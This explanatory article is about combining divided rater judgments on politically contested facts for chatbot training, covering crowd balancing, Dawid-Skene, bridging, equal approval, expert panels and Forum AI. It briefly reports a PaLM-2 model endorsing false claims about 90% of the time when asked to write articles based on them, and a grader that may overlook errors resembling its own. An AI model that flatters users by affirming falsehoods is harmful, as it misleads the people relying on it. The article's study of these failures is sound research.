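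Graders that agree can also share an error. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three AI judges scored test answers on a scale where positive numbers meant left-leaning. On average, they gave a clearly left-leaning answer 50, a clearly right-leaning one −62, and a balanced one 16. The judges agreed closely, but all three placed the balanced answer left of centre. The test used only one answer of each kind, so the "balanced" answer may in fact have leaned left.

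In *Fact or Fiction?* (Chatrath, Lotif and Raza, 2024), five small open models labelled political news articles as factually correct or incorrect, and matched the gold labels between 74.5% and 89.3% of the time. All five did better after seeing five labelled examples. But AI models had first chosen the gold labels by majority vote, and people then reviewed them. Any error that most of those models shared and the reviewers missed would have counted as a correct answer.

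Some models avoid giving a verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims when it had no outside sources. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models performed well on political claims when they could consult a curated collection of professional fact-checks, and urged caution about using chatbots without one.

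Graders also tend to choose neutral labels when the material is plainly one-sided. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, label 280 tweets as for abortion, against it or neither. The gold labels classed 67.5% of the tweets as against. Zephyr labelled only 27.9% that way and the other two models 43.9% each, mostly because they labelled too many tweets as neutral. Of the three changes Kotte tried to the instructions, asking for reasoning first gave the best result, raising one model's figure to 53.9%. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered the same model's figure to 37.1%.

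These were small models, and recognising a tweet's stance is a different task from judging a fact. But if a grader has the same tendency with factual claims, it will favour the answer that calls the cause of warming debated, because that answer sounds moderate. A developer could also build this preference into the reward by accident. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes an AI judge that places an answer on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing example, with "balanced" at the midpoint. The scale is meant to measure slant in framing and wording, where a midpoint makes sense. But if one example stated the cause of warming correctly and the other denied it, rewarding answers at the midpoint could encourage false balance.

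Overall figures can conceal such errors. Zephyr classified 43.0% of another set of tweets as hate speech, which was exactly the right share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the two kinds of error cancelled out. A grader of political facts could likewise favour each side's answers equally often and still be wrong about many of them. Kotte recommends comparing a grader with a sample of gold labels before using it at scale, and counting each type of error separately. A developer checking a grader of political facts would need separate error rates for settled claims that the left tends to reject and those that the right tends to reject.

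## Combining divided ratings without a simple majority

A developer with divided ratings can change how it counts them. In the two-group example, the majority's choice depended on how many raters came from each group. Researchers have looked for rules whose results depend less on the make-up of the pool. Some of these rules are designed to find the correct answer, and others to find an answer that both sides accept, whether or not it is correct.

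### Politically balanced crowds

The simplest change is to give each political side equal weight, however many raters it has. The developer averages the ratings within each side, then averages the two results. In the 30/70 pool, the accurate answer about warming got 41% of all votes. With equal weights, it gets (90% + 20%) / 2 = 55% and wins.

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested balanced crowds on 207 news articles. Facebook's algorithms had flagged most of the articles as possibly false, widely shared, or about civic or health topics. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 20 articles after seeing only the headline and opening lines, while three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The fact-checkers'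 ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the lay raters could see who had published the article, the ratings of a balanced crowd of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.58, and those of a crowd of 22 at 0.66.

The comparison slightly favors the crowd because it uses the average of three fact-checkers' ratings, which is less noisy than any one fact-checker's. Still, a crowd of 26 raters was good at telling true articles from the rest, scoring a randomly chosen true article above one that wasn't true 86% of the time. The figure was 90% or more on articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, which are the closest to settled claims, and below 80% where they didn't. Crowds agreed with the fact-checkers as closely on political articles as on other ones. Ten ratings per article cost about 90 cents.

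Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, yet a crowd of only Democrats did not agree with them significantly more than a politically balanced crowd did. In a large enough crowd, the weaker raters' errors mostly cancelled out.

With two answers and equal weights, this cancelling lets the accurate answer win only if the shares of the two sides that choose it add up to more than 100%. Shares of 90% and 20% are enough, but with 90% and 5% the accurate answer would lose with 47.5% of the weighted vote. Balancing can correct for which raters the developer recruited but not for a side that is almost unanimously wrong, though few of the Facebook articles probably divided people that sharply.

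Someone must also choose which groups to balance. The two American parties are nearly equal in size, but Allen and colleagues warn that elsewhere a majority of raters could rate falsehoods about a minority as true.

### Estimating which raters are reliable

Another approach ignores raters' politics and estimates their skill. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which two statisticians published in 1979 to reconcile doctors' conflicting records of the same patients, does this without any gold labels. A common way to run it has four steps:

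1. Take the majority's choice on each item as a provisional label.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability from how often the rater matches those labels.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the labels stop changing.

In a simplified version for choices between two options, a rater with estimated reliability q gets the weight ln( q / (1 − q) ). A reliability of 50% gives a weight of zero, 80% gives 1.39 and 99% gives 4.60. This works well when raters err independently, because careless raters then seldom match the rest and soon lose influence.

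Suppose, however, that five raters judge 100 pairs of answers. On 80 pairs about ordinary subjects, all five choose the accurate answer. On 20 pairs about global warming, three prefer the answer that presents it as debated, and two prefer the direct answer. Measured against the majority's labels, the three raters appear 100% reliable and the other two 80%. Reweighting the votes therefore leaves the labels unchanged, and the loop stops. If a perfect record is counted as 99% reliability, one rater who is wrong about warming can now outvote three who are right, with a weight of 4.60 against their combined weight of 4.16.

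If all 100 pairs concerned warming, the two correct raters would match none of the labels. Their weights would turn negative, and each vote they cast for the direct answer would count as evidence against it. Reversing every label would fit the votes equally well, so the algorithm would reach the wrong solution only because it started from the majority. A developer can prevent this by supplying gold labels for some of the settled claims that raters dispute. Gold labels on chemistry or geography wouldn't help, because all five raters already rate those subjects perfectly.

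Developers can also drop raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) searched two datasets for people who had scored the same or similar material differently. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. In the other, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

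Inconsistent raters thus made the results more lenient. The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily correct, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out such raters improves a reward model. Raters' ideology explained little of their inconsistency, so such a filter probably wouldn't remove more raters from one political side than the other.

The filter would mostly remove people who are guessing about warming. It would keep raters who reject the science every time, because their answers are perfectly consistent. If 40 raters in a pool of 100 firmly accept the science, 20 firmly reject it and 40 guess, splitting evenly, removing the guessers raises the accurate answer's share from 60% to 67%. But if 25 accept the science and 35 reject it, the same filter lowers the share from 45% to 42%.

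### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduces a way to find the correct answer when only a minority gives it, without knowing beforehand who is in that minority. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose a different one.

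One example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. If 60% say yes but the average prediction was 75%, "no" is more common than predicted, so the method selects "no", which is correct.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals and by 14% on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues also prove that it always selects the best answer the available evidence allows, provided that people reason ideally and agree on how votes would divide if each answer were true.

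Raters could apply the method to the warming question by choosing an answer and predicting how many other raters would choose the direct one. The table uses the vote shares from the two-group example and invented predictions.

| What raters believe about each other | Chose the direct answer | Average prediction | Answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics assume that most people share their doubts | 41% | 28% | Direct |
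| Sceptics assume that the media have convinced most people | 41% | 58% | Debated |
| Most raters overestimate how many accept the science | 62% | 70% | Debated |

In the first row, the 41% who choose the direct answer know that many people doubt the science, and predict that 40% of raters will choose it. The other 59% predict 20%. The average prediction is 28%, so the direct answer is more popular than predicted and the method selects it. In the second row, the direct answer's supporters predict 55% and the sceptics predict 60%. The direct answer is now less popular than predicted, so the method rejects it. The third row is worse, because the method overturns a correct majority.

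Prelec told Princeton Engineering that, very roughly, "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". A person who knows an obscure fact expects to be in the minority, but so does a person who thinks the authorities are hiding the truth. Prelec and colleagues advise care with controversial topics for a different reason: people might submit false predictions to help their side. They suggest a scoring scheme that rewards honesty, but it would not help with partisans who are sincerely mistaken about what other people think.

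### Letting the developer choose a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose whose votes count, but make that choice explicit. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280 whose gender, race, politics and other traits were recorded. The model predicts how each person in the pool would rate a new comment.

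The developer then specifies the makeup of a 12-seat jury, for instance six conservatives and six liberals. The program draws 100 juries that match this makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of the 100 averages. When 16 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, the verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments. Most of these were comments on which the original raters had disagreed.

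In the two-group example, a jury with six members from each group would cast an average of 6.6 of its 12 votes for the direct answer to the warming question. Moving one seat from the first group to the second would lower this to 5.9, just short of half. The result therefore depends on whoever assigns the seats. Gordon and colleagues accept this, claiming only that the procedure is fair and open, not that its outcomes are. They point out that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and they want organisations to publish their juries so that outsiders can object. Publication would also help with contested facts, since a reader could at least see that a model's account of the climate depended on who held a particular seat.

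### Bridging on Community Notes

Bridging rewards an answer when people who usually disagree approve of it. Its largest test is Community Notes, where users of X, formerly Twitter, write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), the pilot displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, and the company later switched to bridging.

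Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the equation at the centre of the system:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The overall mean μ is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept i_u is higher for people who rate generously, and the note intercept i_n is higher for notes that people like whatever their viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion, which the program works out from the ratings alone. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

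The base model decides publication only by the note's intercept, with a cutoff of about 0.40. The working system adds other conditions, such as a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5 and a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. During fitting, the program penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

In a simplified case, μ is 0.2, there are no rater intercepts or penalties, and one group of raters is at +1 and the other at −1. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second find a note helpful, the equation fits exactly with a note intercept of 0.35 and a note factor of 0.35, and the note fails. It fails even if the first group supplies nine in ten raters, which would put the note's overall approval at 83%. A reworded note that 85% and 50% find helpful has an intercept of 0.475 and passes. In this case, bridging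 amounts to requiring high approval from a balanced crowd, except that the program infers which side raters are on, so nobody has to ask about their politics.

There is good evidence that bridging finds agreement. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, used surveys to show that bridging picks notes that people of different political affiliations find helpful, and does so better than a method without it. The evidence that these notes are accurate is more limited. *Community Notes* (2025) cites emerging research in which notes with "helpful" status also tended to be accurate, at least in some domains. Raters seem to respond to evidence. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which a link to an outside source more than doubled the odds that someone would judge a note helpful.

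They also cite research in which raters judged the same content differently depending on their own politics. In their analysis, X seldom published notes on divisive subjects. It published 9.0% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and 8.7% of those about climate, compared with 27.2% of those about scams. Many of the unpublished notes may have been wrong or badly written, so these figures don't show how many accurate corrections the system withheld.

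A single scale of opinion may also be too simple. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the equation with two scales to 212.9 million ratings. The first scale resembled left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters on the first scale, 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second were published, compared with 11.7% of those that divided them most. A note that cites a public health agency can therefore satisfy both parties and still go unpublished because some raters distrust the agency.

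Organised voting is another weakness. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked subscribers to vote the note down, and it lost that status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the article counts at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. A developer that assigns answers to its own raters is much less vulnerable to such campaigns. It can also wait for enough votes, whereas on X a slow correction misses many of the post's readers.

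### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed a related rule for chatbots in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025). A chatbot should give the answer that an equal percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval.

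Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn the idea into a procedure. They survey people on both sides of an issue and calculate each answer's approval scores from each side, s₁ and s₂. They discard an answer if another scores higher on one side and no lower on the other. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between its two scores, |s₁ − s₂|.

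They tested this on 20 American policy issues with 7,434 people and 1,600 AI-written answers. The most successful format was a "balanced" answer, with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. It was the maximum-equal-approval answer on 60% of issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, its approval averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and below 0.5 with the other.

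These were all questions of value. Stray and colleagues deliberately asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. The format that won on carbon taxes would produce false balance if a developer applied it to the cause of warming. The proposal also has no test of evidence to decide who counts as a side. One option they discuss would represent any position that enough people hold, whether or not it is plausible. When a settled fact is politically disputed, by definition enough people reject it for their position to qualify.

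### When the fact survives and when it disappears

Whether these rules keep the fact about warming depends on what sceptical raters dislike about the direct answer. Suppose the developer tests three answers. The careful one names human activity as the main cause, explains the evidence in neutral terms and leaves policy out. The vague one says that the climate is changing and that people disagree about what to do, without naming a cause. The third is the debated answer. The table uses invented figures. Each cell shows the percentage of people who approve of the answer, first among those who accept the science and then among those who reject it.

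| Answer | Sceptics dislike the usual wording | Sceptics dislike the fact itself |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% / 74% | 80% / 30% |
| Vague | 60% / 62% | 60% / 62% |
| Debated | 35% / 70% | 35% / 70% |

Bridging and maximum equal approval work best when sceptics objected only to a scolding tone or an implied carbon tax. Raters on both sides then prefer the careful answer to both alternatives, so each method selects it, and users get an accurate answer that more of them will accept.

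If sceptics object to the fact, both rules select the vague answer. It has the highest average approval, 61% compared with 55% for the careful answer, and the smallest gap. It contains nothing false, but it doesn't answer the user's question about what causes global warming.

The two rules can also pick different answers. If half the sceptics approved of the careful answer, its average would rise to 65% and simplified bridging would pick it. Maximum equal approval would still pick the vague one, because the two sides' approval rates differ by only 2 points for that answer and by 30 for the careful one. Requiring equal approval gives the less satisfied side more power to remove a statement.

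When no Community Note gets broad approval, X displays none, so readers miss a correction but aren't shown a new error. A chatbot lacks this protection because it usually has to answer. A language model trained on bridging scores would learn to write whichever available answer scored best, even if that answer scored well by leaving out the disputed fact.

Stray and colleagues anticipate the objection that approval isn't truth. They reply that most controversial questions involve values as well as facts, and that many apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to believe. They also expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would tend to make the winning answer more accurate. In the table, people who accept the science object in this way, marking the debated answer down heavily. Stray and colleagues also argue that a source trusted by both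 sides is valuable in itself, and that shutting out a widely held view may drive its holders away from shared sources and from democratic politics. An accurate chatbot also can't correct the beliefs of sceptics who refuse to use it.

The argument about trust is persuasive for wording. The expectation about accuracy is untested, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge, and it is weaker for omissions than for falsehoods, because people notice a claim they think is wrong more readily than one that is missing. Stray wrote in 2025 that it is possible to deceive people using only true facts. He also rejected the idea of a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind, because it would have to hide good arguments. The vague answer similarly withholds relevant information.

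A developer could keep most of the benefit by first discarding every candidate that doesn't state the settled fact, then using bridging or equal approval to choose among the rest. In the table's last column, this would leave only the careful answer, with 30% approval among sceptics, and the developer could look for wording that more of them approve of. But someone other than the raters would have to decide which facts an answer must contain.

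### Use in training language models

Very little of this evidence comes from training a chatbot. Allen and colleagues studied news articles, and Prelec and colleagues studied quiz questions and expert judgements. Gordon and colleagues did train a model, but it classifies comments rather than writing answers. Stray and colleagues surveyed people about chatbot answers but didn't train a model on the results. Rater filtering is the closest to current practice. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed data collected for aligning chatbots, and OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters for agreement with its researchers. Dawid-Skene is a standard tool for cleaning labelled data, though AI companies seldom disclose how they combine preference votes.

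*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes "reinforcement learning from community feedback", in which a language model would learn to write notes that score well with Community Notes raters. No published model appears to have been trained on bridging scores, which require agreement between opposing camps. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a method it carried out, but its feedback consists of citations to scientific papers, which measure popularity among researchers and don't require such agreement.

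## Letting experts decide

A developer who wants every answer about global warming to state the cause can have specialists judge those answers instead of ordinary raters. Ordinary raters would still rate most answers, since they do well enough on subjects like chemistry and recipes. Specialists would see only the items that ordinary raters tend to get wrong for political reasons.

### From a flagged item to a gold label

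The developer first has to find the items that need an expert. A divided vote is an obvious but crude signal. In the 30/70 pool, five randomly drawn raters would split on about 92% of pairs about warming. If raters choose the better answer 80% of the time on ordinary subjects, five of them would also split on 67% of those pairs, far too many to send to experts. A split along party lines is a better signal, but to spot one the developer must know the raters' politics or infer their viewpoints from the ratings, as Community Notes does. Adding a list of sensitive topics takes little work and also catches claims that nearly the whole pool gets wrong.

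Reviewers then judge each flagged item separately and record their reasons and sources. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure used by the company Forum AI, in which at least two subject specialists label each item and a more senior expert decides if they disagree. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a similar procedure for claims taken from AI answers. Three annotators judged each claim, an automatic rule settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two more people discussed the rest.

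The reviewers' decision becomes a gold label. For the warming question, the label might include the verdict that the direct answer is better, the finding that human activity is the main cause, the evidence the reviewers relied on, and the date. Most simply, a developer can replace the raters' votes with the label. A developer can also show it to raters or AI graders as a worked example. The reasons may then matter more than the verdict because they apply to similar questions.

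Gold labels can also determine how much each rater's vote counts. Under the Dawid-Skene weighting, a group A rater who matches 90% of the gold labels on warming would get a weight of 2.20, and a group B rater who matches 20% would get −1.39. A negative weight reverses a rater's votes. A developer could avoid this by setting negative weights to zero, but that would leave the warming question entirely to group A. If the gold labels were wrong, it would discard the votes of the raters who were right.

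### What experts rule on

A verdict on the warming question combines three judgments that require different skills. Climate scientists are best placed to judge whether human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950. Whether qualified researchers still seriously dispute this is a question about the state of the field, which a scientist from a neighbouring discipline may judge better than a specialist committed to one theory. Editors should decide how an answer presents the finding and how much it says about people who reject it, because knowledge of the atmosphere doesn't help much with those choices.

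Gold labels can mislead if they don't distinguish established facts from open questions. Forum AI's fact-checkers mark a claim "false" only when clear evidence contradicts it. They mark every other claim "true", even if the evidence is ambiguous or experts legitimately disagree. This is a cautious way to count a chatbot's errors, but the labels would be hazardous as training data, because "the COVID-19 virus came from an infected animal" and "the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory" could both be marked "true". A developer needs a separate label for open questions.

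### How far experts agree

Fact-checking organisations seldom contradict one another outright. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) examined 749 claims that two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, had both checked. The ratings were identical for 521 claims (69.6%). Most of the other 228 differed because the organisations used different rating scales, emphasised different parts of a claim, or had checked claims that only looked alike. In 13 cases, they had checked the claim at different times. Lee and colleagues found one real contradiction, over whether the politician Ben Carson meant only immigrants when he wrote about "anyone" involved in voter fraud.

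Experts find it harder to agree on how false a statement is. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post rated statements by Donald Trump during his first term. Their ratings of how deceptive a statement was had a correlation of only 0.45. The two nearly always agreed on whether a statement was true or false, but the Post's database held only statements it considered false or misleading. They could therefore contradict each other only on the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and they did so on one of them.

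Fact-checking organisations also choose what to check, and they may prefer claims with a clear answer. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that only one in ten statements had been checked by both the Washington Post and PolitiFact. Lee and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. This gives some reason to trust fact-checkers on settled claims, but not to treat every political verdict as settled.

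Experts agree less when researchers choose the items. In Allen and colleagues' study of news articles, all three fact-checkers put an article in the same category 49.3% of the time, and all three chose different categories 8.7% of the time. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on others. Experts also disagree on topics that aren't political. For *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), three meteorologists labelled 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral. Any two of them agreed on 46–57% of the claims and gave opposite verdicts on 10–14%.

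Wilde and colleagues report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed rate of disagreement and D_e is the rate expected by chance. Forum AI's specialists scored 0.39 on whether claims were true. Alpha can be low even when raters usually agree. If the specialists marked about a fifth of the claims false, chance disagreement would be 32%, and an alpha of 0.39 would mean that two specialists agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim, for example whether "most states" had criticised the UN Security Council.

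The specialists agreed more on whether an answer was neutral, with an alpha of 0.72, probably because Forum AI gave them a detailed flowchart for neutrality. Precise rules can make experts more consistent, but applying a bad rule consistently still produces bad labels.

Experts and ordinary raters often reach the same verdict. In *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023), Community Notes contributors agreed with professional fact-checkers on 80.2% of the posts both had assessed. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) also found that lay ratings of political statements rose with experts' ratings. *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?* extends such comparisons to statements about COVID-19. Experts therefore add most on the minority of items the crowd gets wrong, which is another reason to flag items carefully.

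### One claim, one divided panel

Suppose five criminologists review the claim "Violent crime fell in the United States in 2022". Three call it true, citing the FBI's first estimate. One calls it false, citing a household survey that showed a rise. The fifth says the claim is too vague to label.

| Decision rule | Gold label | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | True | Answers that report a fall beat answers that explain the conflict. |
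| Unanimity | None | The developer drops the item or falls back on ordinary votes. |
| Published dissent | True, by 3 votes to 2, with reasons | The result depends on how the developer uses the reasons. |

Majority rule gives a claim that three of five experts accept the same label as one that all five accept. Requiring unanimity avoids that mistake but lets a single dissenter block a label on a claim about, for example, the cause of global warming. If each qualified expert independently has a 3% chance of dissenting from a settled claim, a panel of ten will be unanimous 74% of the time and a panel of fifty only 22%.

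Publishing the dissent keeps the most information, but a developer can easily lose it in training. If the reward model learns only that 60% of experts prefer "true", tuning with β at 0.1 and equal starting odds will favour that answer by about 58 to 1. The written reasons are more useful than the vote count because they show that nobody on the panel disputes the figures. The developer can replace the claim with two narrower ones, that the FBI's first estimate showed a fall and that the household survey showed a rise. All five experts should accept both. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues more generally that disagreement among experts can be part of what researchers need to understand, rather than just noise to remove.

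Whether a claim is settled is a separate question, and a high threshold of agreement, short of unanimity, seems the best compromise for deciding it. If each expert has a 3% chance of dissenting, at least nine of ten will agree about 97% of the time. If each instead has a 60% chance of calling the claim true, at least nine will agree on a verdict only about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the experts judge independently.

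### Trusted Source Alignment

A developer can also use verdicts that fact-checkers have already published. Google Research published an early test of this idea, *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when a question is uncertain or controversial. The researchers collected 20,871 claims from fact-checkers certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, which assesses its members every year on non-partisanship and openness about sources, funding and methods.

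The main test used the 14,225 claims with a clear verdict. For each one, the researchers gave a model the date and country, asked "Is it true that…?", and required a yes or no. Fact-checkers mostly pick doubtful claims, so a model that always said no would be right 88% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true claims and on false ones, which gives such a model 50%. The smallest version of Google's PaLM-2 scored 51%, and the largest 80%.

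The model's answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The researchers ran further tests on the middle-sized version, which accepted 67% of the true claims when asked the neutral question. When the prompt began with "I saw something today that claimed", the model rejected 44% of them. Asked to write a short article based on a false claim, it went along with the claim about 90% of the time. It would even explain why Munich is the capital of Germany. A model can agree with the fact-checkers when asked a neutral question and still write the opposite when a user asks for it, so gold labels need to cover leading requests as well as neutral questions.

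The method's limits still apply, although PaLM-2 is long out of date. Bashlovkina and colleagues measured agreement with trusted publishers rather than truth, and acknowledged that those publishers make mistakes. They also thought the list of sources should ideally come from a consensus among publishers rather than from one certifying body. Published verdicts are also limited in coverage, because fact-checkers examine what politicians and social media users say. The claims in a chatbot's answers usually have no published verdict, so *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* had to verify each one from scratch.

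Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) gathered 118,112 fact-checks from 39 organisations in *FACTors*. They kept conflicting verdicts on the same claim separate instead of taking a majority, so that others could weight the organisations by credibility. Their trial formula raises an organisation's score according to its rank on measures such as experience, number of fact-checks and length of reports, and lowers it for apparent political bias. They offer the formula only as a demonstration, and its obvious flaw is that it rewards organisations for publishing many long reports without measuring whether their verdicts were right.

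### Forum AI's expert-trained graders

Forum AI has built the most complete public example of an expert panel for political answers. Campbell Brown, a former news anchor who once ran news at Meta, co-launched the company with $3 million in seed funding (Axios, *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI*, 2025). Nearly everything known about its method comes from the company, which markets itself as an independent evaluator.

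According to Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, the company interviews experts in intelligence, journalism, research and foreign policy about how they judge a difficult answer. It turns the interviews into criteria, has experts apply them to real chatbot answers, and revises the criteria until the experts agree well enough. It then adjusts AI graders to reproduce the experts' verdicts and reasoning. The hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel and the company's leadership. In *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall, an adviser to the company, says that where the evidence is overwhelming, AI should be "decisive rather than hiding behind false balance".

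The published results are better for tone than for facts. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports 86% agreement between its graders and the expert consensus. The company's paper uses F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. The graders scored 0.86 on neutrality but only 0.75 on whether a claim was true. The fact grader often rejected claims that the experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that 60% were correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. Some of the grader's apparent errors were therefore faults in the experts' labels, as one might expect when experts mark doubtful claims "true". Because the review covered only rejected claims, it can't show how many false claims the grader accepted.

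The choice of grader also weakens the claim to independence. The fact grader runs partly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 did best of the four chatbots it graded. The grader found at least one false claim in 8.9% of GPT-5.5's answers, compared with 24.6% of the runner-up's. GPT-5.5 may have been more accurate, but a grader is also less likely to detect mistakes it would make itself. Outsiders can't fully check the neutrality rules because the flowcharts are proprietary. Forum AI describes its experts' judgements as a training signal for chatbots, but its published results cover grading and don't show how training on those judgements affects a chatbot.

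### Objections to expert authority

Many people distrust expert panels because they expect them to favour one side. Allen and colleagues cite a poll in which 70% of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, thought fact-checkers were biased. Altuncu and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on fact-checkers' reports and found more organisations leaning left than right, although they caution that the classifier is imperfect. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) scored the tone of coverage from −1 to 1 and found that three American organisations were strongly negative about Trump, with scores from −0.48 to −0.61.

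A negative tone doesn't make a verdict wrong, and a politician who makes many false statements will attract critical fact-checks. One of the three organisations, Check Your Fact, was founded by the conservative Daily Caller and was as negative as PolitiFact. The high agreement between organisations doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because people with the same political outlook can make the same mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by recruiting qualified experts with different politics and testing the panel on settled claims, some unwelcome to one side and some to the other. But it should not reserve seats for people because they reject the claim under review, since that would create false balance.

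Experts can also agree too early, as they did in 2020 over the claim that COVID-19 was man-made. Gold labels make such mistakes more damaging because they replace a divided vote with a unanimous one, which hides any doubt from the model. The best protection is to ask separately whether a question is settled and to date the answer. In April 2021, Snopes rated as unproven a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated it false three days later. A developer who had treated "unproven" as a provisional label could have updated it without having taught the model anything wrong in the meantime. Reviewing old labels on a schedule, and whenever major new evidence appears, would catch some of the remaining mistakes.

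A deeper objection is that appointing experts only moves the political dispute from the claim to the choice of panel. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* concedes that selecting experts is arguably the most consequential design choice. The company relies on its experts' public reputations to keep them honest, and says that bipartisan representation matters but isn't an end in itself. These safeguards are unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts climate scientists.

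Moving the dispute from the facts to the choice of experts still has some value. A developer can set general rules for choosing experts before anyone knows which claims they will judge, which makes it harder to pick a panel for its conclusions. It can also publish the members' names, reasons and dissents, so that critics can point to a specific mistake, which they can't do when raters vote without explanation. This may not convince people who reject the science, but the developer's immediate aim is to label claims accurately, which doesn't require their agreement.

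Having experts check contested claims would cost less than it might seem. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* reports a cost of about $7.50 to verify a claim from scratch. At that price, checking a separate claim for each of the roughly 1,500 contested comparisons in the earlier example of 77,000 would cost under $12,000. Senior scientists would charge far more, but many comparisons concern the same claim, so one ruling on the cause of warming could settle hundreds of them. Expert review also takes time, but delay matters most for breaking news, where few claims are settled anyway.

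Supply is a more serious constraint for developers who would rather use published verdicts than pay for new ones. The Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, down from a high of 464 in 2024. More than 30 projects stopped posting in 2025, while 10 opened. The Washington Post has ended its Fact Checker column, one of the two sources that Markowitz and colleagues compared.

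## Requiring sources and showing raters the evidence

A developer can also make the model supply evidence and have ordinary raters check it. The model supplies a passage from a named source with each factual sentence in its answer, and raters judge whether the passage supports the sentence. They can do this without knowing whether the sentence is true.

### A narrower question

Suppose the direct answer states that human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950 and quotes a national academy of sciences saying so. A rater who thinks the academy is wrong can still see that the quotation matches the sentence. The debated answer claims that scientists have not settled the matter, and the model will have trouble finding a scientific body that agrees. Even a rater who likes that answer should mark its main claim as unsupported.

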